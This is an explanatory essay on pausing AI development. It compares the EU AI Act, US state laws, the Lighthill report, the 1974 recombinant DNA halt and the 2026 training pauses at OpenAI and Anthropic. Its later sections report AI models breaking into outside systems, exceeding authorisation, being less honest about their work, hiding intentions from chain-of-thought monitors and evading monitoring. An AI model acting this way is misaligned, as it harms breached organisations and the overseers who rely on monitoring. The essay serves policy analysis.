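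The Commission is supposed to update the threshold as technology changes. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would keep the rules focused on the few most advanced models as training runs grow. But a model that can help with a cyberattack remains dangerous after more advanced models appear, and by then training a new model with the same capability takes less compute. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that capability. It can't both raise and lower the threshold, so its power to designate smaller models individually will probably become more important.

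### What developers changed

Developers have published more about safety since 2023, but many started before the Act required anything. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Act and the code may have made these frameworks harder to abandon and encouraged later developers to write their own.

The same is true of much outside testing. British and American government institutes were testing frontier models by agreement well before August 2025. By 10 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to a Mythos model before August 2026, while the Commission still couldn't demand it. Virkkunen had by then pointed out that access would soon be mandatory, so the coming powers may have helped prompt the offer.

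The Act's clearest effect is on what companies tell the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic have sent it incident reports and answered its questions, which they would have had much less reason to do without a legal duty. But compliance is uneven. More than 30 companies still hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data a year after that requirement took effect.

It is harder to show that the Act has kept models out of Europe. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot there months late, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a Llama model that handles images from Europe, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its main dispute was over data protection law. Both decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it cancelled or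 slowed a training run because of those duties.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI models. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and generally report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU may not be able to demand such summaries. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, which is about equal to eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

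New York's law is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives officials the Commission's power to recall a model.

The White House and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill would have discouraged states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration objected to. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding these laws still depends on Congress or the courts.

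### Europe's market as a lever

American courts and Congress can't cancel the EU's rules. Supporters of those rules hope companies will follow them everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more, an outcome the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This works well for safety testing, since a developer that has tested a model for the EU doesn't need to test it again for Brazil. The effect is weaker for limits on what a model may do, because a developer can switch a feature off only in Europe or release the model there later.

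Companies can also stay in Europe and lobby for weaker rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on key parts of the AI Act, covering both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. Most of these will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for systems built into regulated products move from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

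Critics see the delay as proof that the industry can weaken the Act by lobbying. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Both explanations are probably partly true. But the general-purpose duties stayed on schedule, and the same package of amendments added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban began on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

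The general-purpose duties may have survived partly because testing, paperwork and incident reports cost frontier developers little compared with a training run, and most of the largest developers had already promised to do some of this. If the EU instead made slower training a condition of selling in Europe, developers would have to weigh European sales against falling behind their rivals everywhere, and some would probably leave the European market.

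## When funders decide what is researched: British AI in 1973 and gene research from 1974

The AI Act applies mainly once a model is on the market. Research funders can act years earlier by choosing which questions to fund. In the 1970s, a British research council lost faith in AI because it seemed to be failing. Around the same time, American biologists halted some of their own experiments because they feared what might happen if the work succeeded.

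### What Lighthill wrote and who asked him

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of science at British universities. By 1971 it was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the University of Edinburgh, which had one of the world's few large AI groups, wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, and had never worked on AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he spent 39 working days on the review and charged £491.40.

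The report was supposed to be independent, but Agar also found that the council had steered Lighthill towards its conclusions. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* goes further and says the purpose was to justify cutting off Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Howe, who later ran the Edinburgh department, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the senior researchers there had fallen out over the aims of the field, and that the council knew. The council also had advice from a panel of its own computing experts, which had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

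*Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI research and four responses to it. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read typed text or assemble products. Category C was computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B was supposed to connect the other two by building "robots", a word he used for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table. He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped, and that B was failing.

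Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has n options at each step and looks r steps ahead faces nʳ possible paths. With 30 options, that makes 24 million paths at five steps and 590 trillion at ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two steps further. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. The best chess programs played about as well as a good county club player, and he thought a general-purpose problem solver was "as remote as ever".

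The published version had no costed recommendations, and Lighthill had removed his comments on particular British projects. But he predicted that work in category B would lose prestige and then funding, and his readers at the council could make that happen.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said that B should stand for basic research, the study of how intelligent behaviour is possible. He argued that the other two categories got most of their new concepts and many of their trained people from B, so a council that funded only A and C would eventually leave them short of both. Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work without asking for their opinions.

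John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, objected in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the categories had no place for the field's main subject, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whether in an animal or a machine. He also thought too many researchers in the field got a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked.

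Even the defenders of British AI saw weaknesses in it. Sutherland thought much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories and that the country had too few good researchers to make use of an immediate £1 million. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, agreed with most of Lighthill's conclusions. He thought the term "artificial intelligence" covered activities too varied for a funder to support or reject as a whole.

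Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, and his forecasts held up fairly well for the period he meant them to cover. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, judged him more often right than wrong, though machine translation had done better than he expected. The general-purpose systems he thought remote arrived decades later, with far more computing power.

They also came out of neural network research, a part of category C that he had recommended keeping. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, describe an early network built at Edinburgh in 1969 that learned to associate pairs of patterns. One of its creators belonged to the group of Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who later supervised the doctorate of Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in modern neural networks. If the council had wanted to prevent today's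 AI, it would have cut the wrong work by following Lighthill's advice.

### What Britain lost, and how much of it was Lighthill's doing

Edinburgh reorganised its AI research in 1974, creating a single department and putting Michie in a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff. Even so, some very good work continued. Until 1976, Michie's former colleagues kept improving Freddy II, a robot that could assemble wooden toys from a heap of parts. David Warren and others produced a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, that was fast and reliable enough for researchers elsewhere to adopt.

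Prolog then helped to restore funding. Howe reports that Edinburgh's version strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese government programme of the 1980s to build computers for AI. Britain responded with its own Alvey Programme in 1983, and the department soon grew from four academic staff to fifteen. The cuts had lasted about ten years, and fear of falling behind another country ended them. Needham had also changed his position by then. In 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the research council and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

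It is hard to say how much of the decline Lighthill caused, because the quarrels at Edinburgh would probably have led to some reorganisation anyway. Agar quotes a 1982 letter in which Lighthill, who had an interest in defending his report, claimed that it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly by sidelining Michie. Lam, a former civil servant, thought the report's reputation did more damage than its text, which most people had not read. He had sat on a government research board and noticed that when its members were unsure, one firmly stated opinion could settle the matter, as it can on a jury. On this account, Lighthill mattered because he alone sounded certain when the council was already undecided.

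AI research continued in other countries. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year, according to Communications of the ACM. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and the richest American laboratories did come under pressure in those years. But that was largely because a 1973 law limited the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, to work with a direct military purpose. Congress passed the law because of worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. By that estimate, ending all British AI research would have removed less than 5% of the two countries' combined total.

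### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he put the experiment off.

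In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but nobody is publicly known to have broken the halt.

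The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American medical research at universities, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

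The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air that flows inward, controlled entry, and safety cabinets for most work |
| P4 | Sealed cabinets, airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste |

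Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. Researchers could use stronger containment of one kind to make up for weaker containment of the other. Most experiments with genes from adult monkeys or humans, for example, needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

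The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants. They didn't bind private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. But the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months from July 1976, then passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

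Researchers racing to make human insulin in bacteria found ways to work around the rules. In 1978 a Harvard group took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it had no P4 facility. Genentech, a company founded two years earlier, won the race with its academic partners by building the insulin genes chemically instead of copying them from human cells. The guidelines were much more lenient toward chemically built genes. Data center developers also work around rules by changing location or method, though in the insulin case the substitute method was arguably safer too.

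### Why scientists complied, and how the rules loosened

Researchers largely complied with the 1974 request, partly because it was narrow and came from the people best placed to do the experiments, including Berg, who was giving up his own work. Few laboratories had the skills, most of their researchers knew each other, and a meeting to decide what came next was already planned. Anyone who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing the result. Researchers and their students would also have been the first to catch a dangerous infection.

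After 1976 scientists also had a financial reason to follow the guidelines. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH grants, including those for work that had nothing to do with genes, so universities set up committees to watch their own staff. Violations still happened. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, and said they had destroyed what they made with it. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines too, because they needed university scientists and public goodwill and saw that Congress might legislate.

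The NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1979. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a germ that causes epidemics. Government scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, fed or injected the bacteria into mice, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. By 1982 most common experiments needed only ordinary precautions, and case-by-case review had replaced the outright bans. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the halt was a mistake.

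The pause delayed the field very little. From 1983, nine years after the letter, American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Unlike measures such as the Texas permit freeze, the rules could also change with the evidence, because they were tied to a question that experiments could answer.

### The pause on making viruses more dangerous

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House similarly stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Three years earlier, scientists in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers had voluntarily paused such work for a year, then resumed it.

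The pause affected about twenty existing projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue, mostly because they were needed for vaccines or surveillance or turned out to be less risky than the wording suggested. The pause ended in December 2017, and the health department replaced it with a review, known as P3CO, in which a panel weighs an experiment's risks and benefits before the department funds it. Very few projects reached the panel, because the agency paying for the research decided which ones to send. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause and told officials to write a stricter policy.

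A funder's rule also fails to cover work that someone else pays for. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. The NIH asked why they had not consulted it. The university said they didn't have to, because NIH grants had not paid for the experiments themselves. In his order, Trump called for a plan to cover privately funded research and acknowledged that this might need a new law.

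### Protective work first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version of this policy, called "differential technological development", in a 2002 paper on risks to human survival. People would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He didn't think anyone could stop a useful technology for good, but people might still influence the order in which technologies arrive. The order matters because a vaccine, for example, is worth much more before a pandemic than after it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into advice for research funders in 2022. A year later, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a related approach that relies more on building defences than on restrictions.

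A common objection is that the same work is often both protective and dangerous. The scientists who altered H5N1 said they were helping others to recognise dangerous strains in the wild. In AI, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out in 2017 how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and safety was one of their main reasons. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant to use, which brought a great deal of money into the field. Sutherland raised an early form of this objection in his reply to Lighthill, arguing that nobody could keep the useful parts of AI while cutting the basic research they depended on.

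The objection is strong against dividing a whole field into good and bad halves but weaker against choosing between individual projects, because some projects help developers much less than others. Better tests for deception in a model, or better ways to stop it from copying its own weights, do little to make the next model more capable. A funder could ask whether a lab indifferent to safety would pay for the project anyway. If it would, public money adds little and may also speed up the dangerous work. The funder will sometimes judge this wrongly, but the choice is worthwhile if it does better than chance.

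### What carries over to AI

The SRC and the NIH had influence because researchers in their fields had few other sources of money. Private capital now pays for almost everything in AI. Britain's Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is among the largest public funds for research on keeping AI systems under control. It began with £15 million, and contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had raised that to about £27 million by February 2026. Its first round supports about 60 projects.

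That is around $36 million, or one part in 20,000 of the $725 billion that the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It would buy just under one megawatt of data center, including chips, at the cost per megawatt of the large Johor site described earlier. A government could not change what OpenAI or Anthropic built by threatening to take away grants of this size.

A halt like the one in 1974 would also be harder to arrange for AI. In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab paused. Most signatories didn't run the labs that would have had to stop, and Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company four months later. A biologist who waited seven months in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a colleague, while an AI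 company that waits can lose customers and investors, and its managers may doubt that competitors abroad will wait too. Biologists could also name the experiments that worried them, but nearly identical training runs can produce a dangerous AI model or a harmless one.

The use of public money to get neglected work done does carry over. Safety research is small enough for modest sums to matter. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the Alignment Project could pay for 180 researcher-years. Labs have good commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, but less reason to pay for research that might show their own safety methods don't work. They have even less reason to develop tools that let a regulator check how much compute they used. Public funders could start with these two kinds of work. Their independence is a bigger advantage than their size. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged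 $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks, and 1% of that would be seven times the Alignment Project's funding, but it would come from a body that controls one of the companies under study.

Governments can also provide computers. In 1973 one of Sutherland and Michie's firmest points of agreement was the need for a PDP-10, the American machine that ran all the important AI software. No British group could easily get one without the council's money. Academics who want to study large models are in much the same position now. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. That is less than 1% of the computing power at the Johor site, but plenty for studying models that others have trained. A team with the whole machine to itself could also pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks,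 so the people who allocate its time should probably ask the same questions about a project as a safety-minded grant committee would.

Procurement gives governments some influence over AI companies. A ministry that buys AI systems can require independent safety tests or prompt reports of incidents, and a supplier that has to meet those terms for one large customer may find it simplest to meet them for all. The sums are still modest. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about two days of OpenAI's recent revenue. But losing a government's approval can frighten other customers, so the threat of losing it may influence a company more than the contract money does.

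Governments won't necessarily use that threat to promote safety. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which put pressure on the company to drop restrictions on Claude's use.

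## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Public funders pay for so little AI research that a few companies now make most of the choices a research council once made. Managers and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other firms decide which training runs to start, which methods to use and which models to release. They can slow down without anyone's permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did several times in 2026, mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

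Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL). A developer first pretrains a model on a vast amount of text, which gives it general knowledge. In RL, the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and an automated grader scores each attempt. Training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. Researchers call a task together with its grader an environment. Many environments let the model run code and use other tools, so it can do damage during RL, before anyone decides whether to release it.

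### What stopped and for how long

In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it shut down a service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at that time.

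OpenAI's second reason to slow down was the cyber ability of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber abilities before. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, but cleared it for release because it judged the new safeguards sufficient.

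After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what Anthropic paused in response.

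OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools. Eight days into the pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's longest pause in training came in November, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident prompted it.

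| What stopped | How long | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Resumed with stronger isolation and more monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted, with some smaller runs still on hold |
| OpenAI: work with tools on its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
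| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Work moved to later models |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Some weeks from late July | Resumed by 31 August under new rules for testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still on hold in early December |

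Each time, the company that had paused decided for itself when to resume. Before its October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

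GPT-6.1 Astra was better at its work than GPT-6 Astra but failed on its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what the user had authorised. In a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, she said OpenAI wants a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but such a model may also push past limits it should respect. A month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-behaved model so far.

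### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If all progress had stopped for those 25 days, OpenAI would have lost 1.1 points of progress. Anthropic paused for six weeks, which at the same rate would come to 1.8 points.

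Both figures are probably too high, because neither company stopped all its research. OpenAI continued smaller training runs. Amodei says Anthropic's smaller experiments are also continuing and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The index can't confirm any of this. It covers released models, and GPT-6 Astra was already close to release when OpenAI paused. Sam Altman said in August that he still expected new models soon and the pause would affect later ones (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Any loss would therefore show up in scores after September. Even then it would be hard to see, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have done without the pauses, and the score for OpenAI's o1 differs by 0.4 points between two editions of the index.

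Customers saw little sign of a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, about three weeks later (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, which is longer than any of the pauses in training. But a company can keep building a successor while it withholds a finished model, so delaying a release reduces its sales more than it slows its research.

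OpenAI's new monitoring could delay it as much as the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If all of OpenAI's compute carried that overhead, the company would get a sixth less work out of its chips. Assuming effective compute grows 15× a year, the delay formula from the first section then gives a setback of 25 days. The true figure is lower, because OpenAI requires this monitoring only for some of its work. The investigation of the July hack was a much smaller burden. Experts told Fortune that its computing cost between $4 million and $15 million, or at most about five hours of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate.

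*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic, but the small gap between labs also means that a pause at one company does little to slow the industry. If the leader stops for six weeks and a rival is a month behind, the rival reaches the same point a month later and the frontier moves on from there. The closest rivals would have to stop too for the frontier to be delayed by the full six weeks.

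### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Companies also make a training choice that affects how well people can supervise the finished model. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A model about to cheat on a task often writes that down. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read the reasoning and alert a person.

The grader in RL could also read the model's reasoning and mark the model down for planning to cheat, but OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent this. If a model loses points for writing "I'll fake the test result", it can regain them by no longer faking results or by no longer writing about it, and training rewards either change. When OpenAI's researchers penalized a model this way in a 2025 experiment, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating, which left the monitor with nothing to find. Both companies' policy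 is therefore to let graders see a model's actions and answers, but not its reasoning.

This policy has several drawbacks. A developer gives up the most direct way to train a model not to plan something harmful, even when the model writes the plan in plain English. The developer also has to keep the reasoning in words, although a model might reason more efficiently in strings of numbers that no person can read. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that does equally well with less reasoning. Using the small model takes more compute.

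The policy is also hard to carry out. In spring 2026 Anthropic discovered that errors in its training setup had caused some runs to train on the model's reasoning. It also had problems with its training environments, which staff were producing faster than they could check. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, reports that OpenAI had also accidentally trained on the reasoning of several GPT-5 models before releasing them. OpenAI said it had found no clear evidence of harm.

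Even so, OpenAI reports that its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), this is why the company wants its first shared safety threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. Anthropic has said much the same about its own models. Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning removes one reason for the model to hide things, but others remain. A more capable model can probably do more of a task without writing anything down. Agents also work for longer and in larger groups, which leaves far more text to check.

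Readable reasoning also has to be monitored to be useful. Before July, OpenAI monitored the training runs it thought riskiest but not every run that used tools. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months, and the company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Better monitoring might have caught this without any change in how OpenAI trained its models.

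### The case for letting companies restrain themselves

A developer can act sooner than anyone outside, because it sees its models' behaviour first. OpenAI cut off its training service on the day it found the intrusion, while California's lawsuit over the same incident came almost four months later. A developer can also be much more precise than a regulator, as when Anthropic kept most of its RL going while it closed the environments that worried it. Developers can also make choices that a legislator might not know about, such as hiding reasoning from graders.

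Many people at the companies want more of this. In July, AI company employees, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed a letter asking the industry to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case one became necessary. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators straight away, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

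On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could tell outsiders whether a pause had happened. But none of these measures obliges a company to slow down, and NDTV Profit noted that the accord isn't legally enforceable.

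Amodei also thinks good practices spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". The two claims are compatible, because a company can raise its rivals' standards while also giving them a reason to hurry.

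### Competition and broken promises

Anthropic's record is one of the best arguments against relying on voluntary restraint. It used to promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it no longer had to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change has some logic, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the new policy doesn't require a pause when the race is close, which is when labs are most tempted to take risks.

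Anthropic did later delay its next model without waiting for anyone else, which critics of the February change might not have expected. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software engineer, doubts that this proves much, since outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule, because the company's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law thus provides some outside check on whether the delay happened, but it doesn't let anyone decide how long the delay should last or whether the work done in the meantime was good enough.

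Outsiders face the same difficulty with OpenAI. Some Chinese commenters suggested in August that a lab could use a safety pause to explain away a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a pause announcement would look much the same either way.

OpenAI was also under pressure to speed up. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were unhappy that it was falling behind Anthropic. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought an agreement would be hard to reach, and the labs had not announced one by early December.

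Both companies now say voluntary measures aren't enough. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require developers to assess a model's risks before each training run and let regulators ban the release of any model that was too dangerous. He also wants every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security research. The company decides what counts as safety research, so the exemption could become very wide.

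Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied a few hours later with a proposal for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

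OpenAI's narrower request to California may be more useful. The company has asked the state to amend its frontier AI law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI already does this, so the change would add little to its work, and its rivals would no longer save compute by monitoring less. The amendment would also cover models inside the lab, which the EU's AI Act may not.

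### Who inside a company can stop a run

At OpenAI, the people on call can stop an individual run. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which should help because a tired engineer at night doesn't have to justify halting an expensive run.

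Executives decide on longer pauses. An internal group advises them under the Preparedness Framework, and the board's safety and security committee oversees the process. Altman was one of the committee's leaders when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024). He left it that September. Since 2025 the committee has had the power to halt releases under conditions set by two attorneys general. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention the committee, so it is unclear whether it had any part in the summer's pauses. A committee that meets occasionally depends on executives to tell it what is happening in training.

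In April, Anthropic gave its security team unusual authority to direct a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Anthropic's directors should be able to overrule Amodei because the company's trust elects most of them, but there is no public sign that they have ever ordered a pause.

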